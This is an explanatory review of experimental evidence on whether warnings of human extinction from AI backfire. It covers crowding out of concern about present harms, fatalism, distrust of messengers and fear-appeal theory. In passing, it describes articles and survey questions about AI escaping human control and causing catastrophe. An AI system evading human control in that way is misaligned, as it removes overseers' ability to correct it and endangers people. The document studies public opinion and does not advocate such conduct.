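# Experimental evidence on backlash against warnings of extinction from AI

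## The claim that extinction warnings backfire, and how it can be tested

Extinction framing presents artificial intelligence (AI) as a threat to humanity's survival or its control over its own future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and in 2023 the warning reached governments and the general public. Some critics say the warning draws concern away from present harms, meaning damage that AI already does or is close to doing, such as bias, misinformation and job loss. Others say it makes people feel helpless or damages the credibility of those who give it.

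A warning causes backlash if it leaves its cause worse off, on a stated measure, than saying nothing would have. The measure has to be stated because the same warning can raise support for regulation and lower trust in the person who gave it. Researchers test for backlash mainly with survey experiments, which randomly assign people to read different texts, so that any difference in the groups' answers must come from the texts or from chance.

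### The 2023 statement and the replies to it

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short statement might open the discussion. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, added that industry and governments should confront the threat to human existence while also dealing with immediate risks such as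 misinformation. The organisers therefore asked for attention to both kinds of risk from the first day, though audiences may not respond that way.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied at once in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, arguing that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. They also warned that the executives who had signed were well placed to gain power from the rules they proposed. In June, *Nature*'s editors published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They called talk of existential risk fearmongering, and held that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The philosopher Huw Price (2024) quotes the editorial in *Big bang, low bar* to dispute it.

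Alex Hanna, a sociologist of technology, and the linguist Emily Bender accused corporate laboratories of publishing pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The real harms they listed were wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers.

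Price answers that sensible governance has to deal with both kinds of risk, and that the larger a possible disaster is, the less probable it needs to be to be worth taking seriously. This is an argument about what people should pay attention to, and it doesn't establish what they do pay attention to after reading a warning.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) addressed the factual question more directly in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They split the distraction argument into four alleged effects of extinction talk: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by technology executives, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for future AI. They found little evidence that extinction talk causes any of these. One of their examples is California, whose governor signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic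 risk. That example is now out of date, because California has since passed an AI safety law, SB 53. Uuk also has a stake in the subject, as an employee of the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. A more serious problem is that nobody can observe how much attention present harms would have received without the warnings.

All four alleged effects concern firms, investors and legislators, so experiments on ordinary readers can test only a narrower version of the argument, in which the warning changes what the public worries about.

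### Five separate claims

Critics often make several claims at once. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that "unrealistic melodrama sucks away attention" from cybercrime and misinformation, and then that the public may end up like the villagers in the story of the boy who cried wolf. These outcomes require opposite reactions, since people distracted by a warning take it seriously and neglect other things, while people tired of false alarms ignore it.

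**Crowding out** means that concern about one risk falls because concern about another has risen. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, call this the distraction hypothesis. It is based on the "finite pool of worry", a theory from environmental psychology that people have a limited capacity for concern. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* presents this theory alongside a rival one, that worry may spill over, so that alarm about one danger raises alarm about others.

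The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a chance to compare attention with concern. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents about climate change in April 2019 and June 2020. Three of four measures of how serious they thought it was showed no significant change, and the fourth fell by 0.10 on a 5-point scale. But climate change received less attention on Twitter, where the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% before the pandemic to 0.064% during it. A study of crowding out therefore has to specify whether it measures attention or concern, because a result on one does not carry over to the other.

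**Fatalism** is the belief that nothing anyone does will change the outcome. It differs from fear, since a frightened person may be eager to act. Its near opposite is perceived efficacy, which is how strongly a person believes that a proposed remedy, such as regulation, would work. Lazar and colleagues wanted experts to stress that the future of AI is "fundamentally within our collective control". This advice fits the worry about fatalism, though they did not accuse the signatories of spreading it.

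**Distrust of the messenger** is a fall in messenger credibility, which is how honest and competent the audience thinks the person or group giving the warning is. The audience can doubt one of these qualities without doubting the other. Lazar and colleagues questioned the motives of executives who profit from a technology and ask the public to trust them to control its dangers. A sincere forecaster whose predicted disaster doesn't happen may come to seem incompetent but still honest.

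A **boomerang** occurs when readers become less worried about extinction after reading a warning. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, a replication study on climate messages, uses the term for any message that has the opposite of its intended effect. It also repeats cautions from Swire-Thompson and colleagues (2020) that many apparent boomerangs come from studies that relied on a single, unreliable question, and that some may arise because participants guess the study's purpose and answer accordingly.

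Calling extinction **a weaker theme** is different from saying that it backfires. A warning of extinction may help the campaign for regulation, but less than a message about children or jobs would. The campaigner then misses out on what the better message would have gained, but there is no backlash, because saying nothing would have been worse.

| Claim | Observation that counts for it | Observation that counts against it |
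|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | People who read the warning are less concerned about present harms than people who read nothing | Their concern is as high or higher, and the estimate is precise enough to exclude a fall that would matter |
| Fatalism | More of them think the outcome settled, or fewer think regulation would work | Belief in remedies holds steady or rises, even if fear rises too |
| Distrust of the messenger | They rate the messenger as less honest or less competent than people who have not seen the warning do | Ratings hold steady or rise, and later messages from the same source persuade as well as before |
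| Boomerang | They think extinction less likely or less serious than people who read nothing | Their worry about extinction stays level or rises |
| Weaker theme | Another message moves people further in the desired direction | Extinction does as well as the alternatives, or better |

Whether crowding out counts as a backlash depends on a person's goals. If extinction warnings make readers worry less about biased software, that is a backlash for someone who wants AI governed well in general, but not for a campaigner who cares only about extinction.

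### Reading the results of an experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a warning about extinction from AI lowers concern about biased hiring software. All the numbers in this example are invented. The researcher recruits 1,000 adults, and a computer gives each an equal chance of being assigned to read a one-page warning or to read nothing. Everyone then rates their concern about biased hiring software from 1 to 10.

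Assigning people to groups by coin toss is called **random assignment**. People who seek out articles on extinction differ from people who avoid them, perhaps in how much they already worry about technology. Random assignment spreads such differences across both groups, and does so more evenly when the groups are larger. The 500 people who read nothing are the **control group**, which provides the baseline. Their concern averages 6.5, while the concern of those who read the warning averages 6.3, so the warning's **average effect** is −0.2 points. The average would be the same if the warning affected people in opposite ways, for example by lowering concern by a full point in half its readers and raising it by 0.6 in the rest.

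A **before-and-after comparison** puts the same question to the same people twice. Suppose both groups averaged 6.6 beforehand, and the average then fell by 0.3 among people who read the warning and by 0.1 in the control group, who read nothing. The warning would account for only 0.2 of the 0.3-point drop. Evensen and colleagues had no unexposed group, since the pandemic reached everyone. They acknowledged that climate protests and wildfires in the same months might have sustained concern that COVID-19 would otherwise have reduced.

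The control group also helps distinguish a warning that backfires from one that is merely less persuasive than another message. Suppose another 500 people read about a job applicant rejected by biased software, and their average is 7.0, which is 0.7 points higher than the average among readers of the extinction warning. Compared with the control group, the applicant's story raised the average by 0.5 and the warning lowered it by 0.2. A message test (any procedure campaigners use to compare messages) without a control group would show the 0.7-point gap but not how much each message contributed to it.

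Researchers often judge the size of an effect by converting it into standard deviations, which lets them compare it with results from studies that used other scales. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. If it is 2 points here, a fall of 0.2 points equals 0.1 standard deviations. Evensen and colleagues treat any effect below 0.10 standard deviations as less than small.

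Even if the warning had no effect, two groups of 500 would rarely have exactly the same average. The **p-value** is the probability that chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the warning had no effect and every other assumption of the analysis held. Here it is about 0.11, so under those conditions about 11 in 100 such studies would show a gap at least this large. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is 0.05 or below, so this one is not. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists the ways readers misuse p-values. A p-value of 0.11 does not mean that the warning has an 11% chance of being harmless, and a p-value above 0.05 does not show that there is no effect.

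The **95% confidence interval** is more informative because it gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. Over many valid studies, 95% of such intervals would contain the true effect. In the example, the interval runs from −0.45 to +0.05. It includes a fall of 0.4 points, which a critic could regard as serious, so the study does not exclude crowding out even though it did not detect it.

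With 4,000 people instead of 1,000, the same fall of 0.2 points would have a p-value of about 0.002 and an interval from −0.32 to −0.08. The larger study would be equally good evidence that crowding out occurs and that it is smaller than 0.4 points. Reporting only that the result was significant would leave out the limit on its size. In the British climate survey, four of five beliefs about whether climate change is real shifted significantly, but by no more than 0.08 standard deviations.

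Most experiments test more than one outcome. If a warning affects none of ten outcomes and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is about 40%, according to *Controlling false positive rates in research and its clinical implications*. **Adjustment for many tests** reduces the risk of such false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 0.05 to 0.005. The larger study would still pass. A less strict method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant.

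Strict adjustment for multiple comparisons makes a true backlash easier to miss, so an adjusted p-value above 0.05 is weak evidence against backlash unless the confidence interval is also narrow.

**Preregistration** means that researchers record their hypotheses, measures and planned analysis before they collect data. *Measuring transparency in the social sciences* explains that this makes it much harder to fit a theory to results they already have. Without it, a researcher could ask about ten present harms, find that concern fell for one, and claim that the study was designed to test that one. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses and report p-values before and after adjustment.

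### Attitudes after minutes, reputations over years

In the example, people answer a few minutes after reading. A later survey of the same people, called a follow-up wave, can show whether the effect has lasted. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* measured its outcomes before a correction, immediately after it and one week later. It also used several questions for each outcome, because answers to a single question are often unreliable.

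Reputational cost means a lasting loss of credibility or access for those who gave a warning, which weakens what they say later. It involves more than an attitude that persists for a week. Access depends on officials, journalists and legislators, and a sample of the general public includes few of them. Their opinion of a messenger also depends on years of repeated warnings, opponents' replies, and how events compare with the forecasts.

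OpenAI's model GPT-5, released in August 2025, disappointed many users. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes the response of David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser: "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Sacks was judging the forecasts by their record at that moment, and faster progress could reverse his judgement. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned of the danger, objected that the case for concern had never depended on the danger being imminent. Participants who read one page and answer at once have no such record to judge, so an experiment of that kind can detect an immediate loss of trust but not one that begins only when a forecast appears to fail.

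## Testing whether extinction warnings crowd out concern about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested crowding out most directly, in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the first half of 2024. They found no consistent sign that reading about extinction lowers concern about present harms, though one result pointed to a fall. The experiments measured individual readers' beliefs, whereas many critics in the 2023 dispute were concerned about the effect on newsrooms, funders and legislatures.

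### Three experiments with news headlines

Study 1 began on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans. Study 2 followed on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 on 13 June with 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited everyone through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and let nobody take part twice. They balanced the samples by ideology and gender, but this does not make the samples representative in other respects.

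Each study had four groups. One group read five headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, each with the opening lines of an article. A second group read five about present harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the answers.

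Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits, using up to three kinds of question:

- **Capability:** how likely it is that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within the next ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the effects would be if it happened.

Participants in Study 1 rated only capability. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed two judgements, how probable a harm is and how bad it would be, so participants in Study 2 rated likelihood and impact separately. Participants in Study 3 rated all three. None of these ratings measures how worried people are. Someone could still believe that AI spreads misinformation but care less about it, and the ratings would not show the change.

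The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines, in points on the scale shown. The adjusted p-values allow for the large number of tests.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Raw p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
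| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability, present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability, present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability, present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact, present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
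| Impact, present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The first three rows show that the headlines had some effect on what people believed about extinction. This matters because headlines that left no impression could not distract anyone from present harms. Of the seven estimates for present harms, six are positive and one is negative. Only the +0.18 estimate from Study 1 stays significant after adjustment.

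The estimated fall of 0.42 points deserves more weight than readers might give it based on its adjusted p-value of 0.051. Adjusting for so many tests can cause a real effect to be missed, and the fall is larger than any of the rises in the table.

The lower severity ratings for present harms are harder to interpret. In the same study, the extinction headlines raised the perceived likelihood of these harms by 0.36 points, although that result did not hold after adjustment. Participants may therefore have come to see present harms as more likely but less serious. Critics would call this distraction. It could also be a contrast effect, in which people rate a biased hiring decision as less serious because they are comparing it with human extinction, even though they care about it as much as before.

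The impact question may also be a poor measure of severity. In Study 3, participants rated the impact of existential risks about as high as that of present harms and of AI's benefits. People who give extinction and biased software similar scores are probably not using the scale to rate how severe each would be.

### How large a fall remains possible

Hoes and Gilardi asked the impact question again in Study 3 and found a rise of 0.11 points (p = 0.45), which they report as no significant effect. Readers can calculate the confidence interval from the estimate and p-value to see how large a fall the result excludes.

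The calculation goes through the standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically lies from the true effect by chance. In a normal distribution, a p-value of 0.45 belongs to an estimate 0.755 standard errors from zero. The standard error is therefore 0.11 ÷ 0.755, or about 0.146. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate:

0.11 ± (1.96 × 0.146) = 0.11 ± 0.29, or about −0.18 to +0.40.

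Study 3 is thus compatible with anything from a fall of 0.18 points to a rise of 0.40 on the ten-point scale. It is evidence against a fall as large as the 0.42 points in Study 2. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, a fall of 0.18 would equal 0.09 standard deviations, which most researchers would consider very small. The same calculation gives an interval of about −0.11 to +0.39 for capability on the ten-point scale, and −0.18 to +0.32 for likelihood.

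These intervals are wide for a sample of 4,800. With 1,200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error would be about 0.08, little more than half the actual figure. Either the ratings varied unusually widely or fewer than 1,200 people per group answered each question.

The estimates of impact in Studies 2 and 3 differ by 0.53 points. Study 2's raw p-value was below 0.005, so its standard error was at most 0.15. Combined with Study 3's standard error of 0.146, that makes the standard error of the gap at most √(0.15² + 0.146²), or 0.21. The gap is therefore at least 2.5 standard errors wide. Chance alone would produce one that large only about once in a hundred times, so Study 3 does not simply cancel Study 2. The one-in-a-hundred figure somewhat exaggerates the conflict, because this pair of results stands out from a longer list.

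Differences between the studies may explain part of the gap. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, while all those in Study 3 were American. Participants in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each type, but those in Study 3 rated every statement. The control group in Study 3 therefore considered all the extinction scenarios alongside present harms, which may have led them to compare the two, as the headlines led other participants to do.

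The simple average of the two estimates for perceived impact is a fall of about 0.16 points, with an interval from roughly −0.36 to +0.05, so a modest fall remains possible. The estimates for capability and likelihood lean towards a rise.

All these figures compare extinction headlines with no headlines. In a newspaper, an article about extinction may replace one about biased software, and readers then miss what the other article would have taught them. Estimating that loss requires comparing the group that read about extinction with the group that read about present harms. The experiments included both groups, but the paper does not report a test of the difference between them.

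The article also leaves out several outcomes listed in its methods section. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how important other societal issues were, which could show whether AI warnings draw concern away from subjects outside AI. They also measured support for a petition on responsible AI development and whether people signed it, and Study 2 added questions about AI policy. Signing a petition takes a little effort, so the signatures could show whether the headlines changed what people were willing to do. The published case that extinction warnings don't distract from present harms relies on ratings of capability, likelihood and impact. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes makes the suitably modest claim that talk of distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to the problems AI causes today.

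### The finite pool of worry

Critics had some reason to expect a different result. In the 1990s, the psychologist Elke Weber developed the idea that people have a finite pool of worry, so worry about a new danger displaces worry about an old one. She used it to explain why public concern about the environment rises and falls.

In an early test, farmers in Argentina rated how much they worried about political, economic and climate risks, then looked at a climate forecast (Grist, 2010). Farmers who became more concerned about the climate became less concerned about politics, according to *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, a review of this research by Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025). Studies of recessions in Britain and the United States also gave the theory some support, since concern about climate change seemed to fall as the economy worsened.

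Part of that support may come from the way pollsters ask the question. Grist reports that when unemployment rose in a California county, fewer residents named the environment as the most important policy issue. Only one issue can be the most important, so a person who becomes alarmed about jobs may stop naming the environment without worrying about it any less. Ratings avoid this problem because a participant can give every risk a high score. Hoes and Gilardi used ratings for their main test, although Studies 1 and 2 also included a ranking.

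COVID-19 then gave almost everyone a new worry at once. Yet Evensen and colleagues found little change in concern about climate change. Three months into Britain's lockdown, 55% of the people they surveyed still considered it the bigger future threat to the world, while 33% chose COVID-19. The researchers suggested that climate change might have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. If so, the theory might still hold for less familiar dangers, and the harms of AI were much newer to the public in 2024 than climate change was in 2020.

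Weber took part in a broader test, *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023). It compared what people in the United States, Italy and China said they worried about during the pandemic with what they, the news and Twitter paid attention to. As worry about COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. The team concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

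The loss of attention could be steep. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, examined all links that Facebook users in the United States shared between August 2019 and December 2020. Sharing of climate content fell by 80% as COVID-19 spread in spring 2020. It recovered briefly during the wildfires and droughts of that autumn, then dropped again.

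A shift in attention may eventually change how much people worry. Leaf Van Boven, a psychologist at the University of Colorado Boulder, and colleagues found in experiments that even briefly directing people's attention to an environmental risk made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing. Van Boven told CU Boulder that a risk also seems less dangerous to people who are not attending to it. This is a problem for survey experiments on crowding out, because asking people about biased software directs their attention to it and may restore concern that had faded.

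Other results from the pandemic and the war in Ukraine are mixed. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite a small fall in climate concern in Norway during the pandemic and a rise across several other European countries. They also cite a large survey experiment by Genschel and colleagues, in which Europeans who read about climate change together with COVID-19 or Russian aggression supported climate policies less than those who read about climate change alone. Because the experiment assigned people to groups at random, it is stronger evidence of crowding out than a trend over time. It measured support for policies, one of the outcomes missing from the main results on AI. But an experiment in Germany found that the war did not reduce people's willingness to support climate action.

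### Whether worries about AI rise together

Unlike war and climate change, which are separate problems, extinction and biased software are both dangers of AI, so a warning about one could make the whole technology look more threatening. The strongest evidence for this comes from Study 1, where headlines about extinction made people more inclined to think AI capable of causing present harms. The increase was 0.18 points on a five-point scale, about two-thirds as large as the effect on existential risks. Study 3 found a smaller increase on the same scale, but it was no longer significant after adjustment.

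The capability question may overstate spillover. Extinction headlines describe AI as extremely powerful, and a reader who accepts this might well conclude that AI is capable of many other things, including discrimination and mass unemployment. The reader could believe this without wanting to prevent those harms any more than before.

People easily confuse correlations in survey data with spillover. Those who fear extinction may also tend to fear job loss, but an anxious temperament or a general distrust of technology companies could cause both worries, so the correlation would not show the effect of a message.

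Concern about extinction and concern about job loss can stay perfectly correlated even when a warning about extinction crowds out concern about job loss. Suppose half the public rates its concern about each at 8 out of 10, and the other half rates both at 4. A warning then raises everyone's concern about extinction by one point and lowers everyone's concern about job loss by one. The first half now gives ratings of 9 and 7, and the second half gives 5 and 3, so the two concerns are still perfectly correlated.

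The same caution applies to research on other dangers. Sisco and colleagues found that worry about COVID-19 and worry about climate change rose together, and that a perceived link between the two did not fully explain this. Everyone lived through the pandemic, so a third cause could have raised both worries. Only randomized experiments can show that a text about one danger changed beliefs about another. Those on AI suggest that such texts slightly raise perceived capability, but their effect on perceived impact is still in doubt.

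### Newsrooms, funders and legislatures

People may be able to worry more about one risk without worrying less about another, but a front page has a fixed size and a Senate committee has a fixed number of days for hearings. The finite pool of attention therefore describes institutions better than the finite pool of worry does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, also distinguishes individuals from institutions when it discusses Hoes and Gilardi. It treats their finding as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

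Extinction has taken up a fairly small share of news coverage of AI. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, analysed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that described negative effects of AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of them. Societal risks, such as job loss and political deception, appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, in 32.9%. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%). *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) likewise found that news coverage emphasised socio-economic and environmental risks.

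Based on these shares, even if every article that mentioned extinction had replaced one about present harms, the loss would have been about 7 in every 100 articles about AI's risks. The true figure is probably lower, because some articles covered several kinds of risk. But counting articles gives a brief mention as much weight as a front-page story. The researchers also used a language model, GPT-4o, to sort the harms, and it put about 15% of the 1,060 summaries they checked into a plainly wrong category. And because they pooled almost three years of coverage, their figures cannot show whether reporting on present harms fell after the warnings of spring 2023.

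American state governments have kept present harms on their agendas. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. Discrimination or toxic content came up in 61% of the reports, compared with 70% of the research documents the team used as a benchmark. Misinformation came up in 44% of the reports and 46% of the benchmark documents. But the committees gave risks less attention than benefits. When the researchers scored how thoroughly each report discussed AI in government services, benefits earned 30 of 36 possible points and risks earned 21.

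*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), a study of six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, also focuses on promised benefits. Leach argues that senators and industry witnesses pushed present harms aside with three ideas: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that America must stay ahead of its rivals. Leach does not list extinction among these ideas, although prominent advocates of the warning testified, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Two of the six hearings were about present problems, namely the future of journalism and election deepfakes.

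Leach aimed to trace industry influence and did not measure how much time each subject received, so the method could have missed some crowding out in the hearings. Still, neither study of American lawmakers identifies extinction as the main topic competing with present harms for attention. On this evidence, a critic who wants more attention for biased software would gain more by challenging the promises of economic growth and medical breakthroughs.

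The critics' clearest example is the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Swoboda and colleagues, who reject the distraction argument overall, accept that the summit emphasised existential risk. They consider this normal for an international meeting, and compare it to climate summits that prioritise global warming over air pollution and habitat loss. The comparison explains why a government might choose such an agenda, but participants still spent less time on present harms than they would have at a summit about those harms. In the United States, by contrast, President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days before the summit, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement.

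Swoboda and colleagues point out that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive grants after the warnings became prominent, and that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew. This is evidence against a collapse of support, but weaker evidence against crowding out, because funding for and interest in every part of AI rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Funding for work on present harms could have grown every year, but more slowly than it would have without the warnings.

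## Testing whether extinction warnings breed fatalism

Critics who worry about fatalism expect people to believe the warning and conclude that they can do nothing to prevent extinction. The two AI experiments that come closest to testing this did not measure whether readers thought the outcome was settled. In one, a frightening article raised support for regulation and for a pause in AI development. In the other, people who read about catastrophe lost some confidence in safety testing.

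### Fear, anxiety, low efficacy and fatalism

Fear is a response to a particular danger, while anxiety is a vaguer unease about the future. Low perceived efficacy is narrower than fatalism, because someone who thinks safety tests are useless may still believe that a ban would work.

The first AI experiment is a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford by Johanna, who summarised it on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the second, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, but they also gave one group a set of alarming articles. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, by Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), reports a much larger experiment on climate change that tested whether gloomy messages discourage effort.

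| Study | Fear and anxiety | Perceived efficacy | Fatalism | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johanna | Fearful and hopeful feelings while reading | Whether regulation would work | Not measured | Support for regulation and a pause; intention to read and talk about AI risk |
| Hou and colleagues | Not measured | Whether safety testing works | Not measured directly; some questions on whether humans could lose control | Not measured |
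| Vlasceanu and colleagues | Several emotions, in the gloomy group only | Not measured | Not measured directly; "helpless" was one of the emotions | Policy support, sharing information, and a task that paid for trees |

### How a threat leads to action or avoidance

The standard theory of how frightening messages fail is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte introduced in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). Earlier theories could explain why such messages often persuade people, but not why they sometimes boomerang. The model covers fear appeals, which describe a severe and likely threat in order to make people follow a recommendation. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, describes how people respond:

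1. **They judge the threat.** They consider how severe the danger is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the message.
2. **They judge the remedy.** If the threat seems serious, they consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If the message doesn't tell them, they rely on what they already believe.
3. **They control either the danger or their fear.** People who believe in the remedy take steps against the danger. People who don't believe in it try to feel less afraid, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or dismissing the message as manipulation.

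A person who learns about skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will plan to use it, but someone who thinks "it's too late for me" will try not to think about skin cancer at all. Other people stop at the first step because they don't feel threatened. In 1988 American authorities urged 80 million households to test for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. The tests were cheap and the problem was fairly easy to fix, but few people responded, because they did not see radon as a serious threat to themselves.

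In this model, perceived threat determines how strongly people react, and perceived efficacy determines whether they act on the threat or avoid thinking about it. A person with moderate faith in a remedy grows more willing to act as the threat increases, up to what Witte calls the critical point. Beyond it, the threat seems too great for the remedy, and the person gives up. A warning about job losses might therefore lead someone to support AI regulation, while a warning about extinction might lead the same person to stop reading.

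Witte suggested that people feel most threatened and least able to respond when a danger is both dreaded and poorly understood, as with nuclear accidents and DNA technology. Extinction from AI seems to belong in this group. After the Chernobyl disaster, European governments tried to reassure citizens that reactors at home were safe. But in a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened. Under Witte's model, a warning should describe a remedy along with the threat.

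The model fits AI less well than it fits skin cancer. People can apply sunscreen themselves, but they cannot regulate AI on their own, so they have to believe both that regulation would work and that their support would help bring it about. Witte also counts angry protests by people who live near a reactor as a way of controlling fear, and so as a failure of the message. A campaign for AI regulation might consider similar protests a success.

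### Evidence from other fear appeals

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. If outcomes are normally distributed, the average person who received a frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

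The team tested two versions of the claim that a frightening message needs to assure people that the recommended action is effective and within their power. The strong version predicts that a message without this assurance backfires, and the weak version predicts only that it works less well. The data supported the weak version but not the strong one. In one pair of samples from a study by Wong and Cappella, for example, a frightening message had almost no effect without the assurance (−0.01 standard deviations) and a large effect with it (0.81).

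Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. They also found no evidence that very frightening messages work less well than moderately frightening ones, which counts against the idea that many people reach a point where more fear makes a message less effective. Some individual samples showed negative effects, but many of these were small, and some would be expected by chance.

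A stricter analysis, *Threatening communication*, included only the six studies it found that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did. In these, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, and the effect was 0.31 standard deviations. The two analyses differ on whether fear works without a remedy, but neither shows that fear alone makes people less likely to act.

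This literature is weakest on behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that a fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

Applying these results to extinction warnings requires some caution. Many of the messages recommended something a person could do alone, such as getting vaccinated, so even people who received no assurance may have known of a remedy. Only 71 of the 248 samples in *Appealing to Fear* included a measure of fear, so the average effect is that of messages meant to frighten people, whether or not they did.

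### Fearful, hopeful and mixed articles about AI

Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. Every article explained that AI was advancing rapidly and might cause a catastrophe, either through human misuse or by escaping human control. The fearful article covered only the risks. The hopeful one highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

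The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Participants rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). In the control group, 2% chose 7 for existential risk, compared with 9% of people who read the fearful article. Those readers were also a third as likely as the control group to choose 1.

Participants also said whether they would support a federal agency that regulates AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support significantly relative to the control group. Support was highest among people who read the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not significant. The fearful article raised support for a six-month pause on certain AI development the most.

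According to Witte's model, the fearful article should have been the most likely to cause avoidance, because it described a catastrophe and offered no remedy. Avoidance would make people less willing to read or talk about AI risk. But people who read either the fearful or the hopeful article said they intended to read and talk about it more over the next six months than the control group did. This is evidence against avoidance, though the effects were fairly small and people do not always do what they tell a researcher they intend to do.

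Support for regulation is weaker evidence against fatalism. Answering "yes" in a survey takes little effort, and a person may favour a regulator while expecting it to fail. Johanna asked how effective regulation would be, and found that higher perceived efficacy partly explained the hopeful article's result. Credibility, which was lower for the fearful article, also partly explained it. The summary doesn't compare perceived efficacy after the fearful article with that in the control group, so it is unclear whether fear reduced it.

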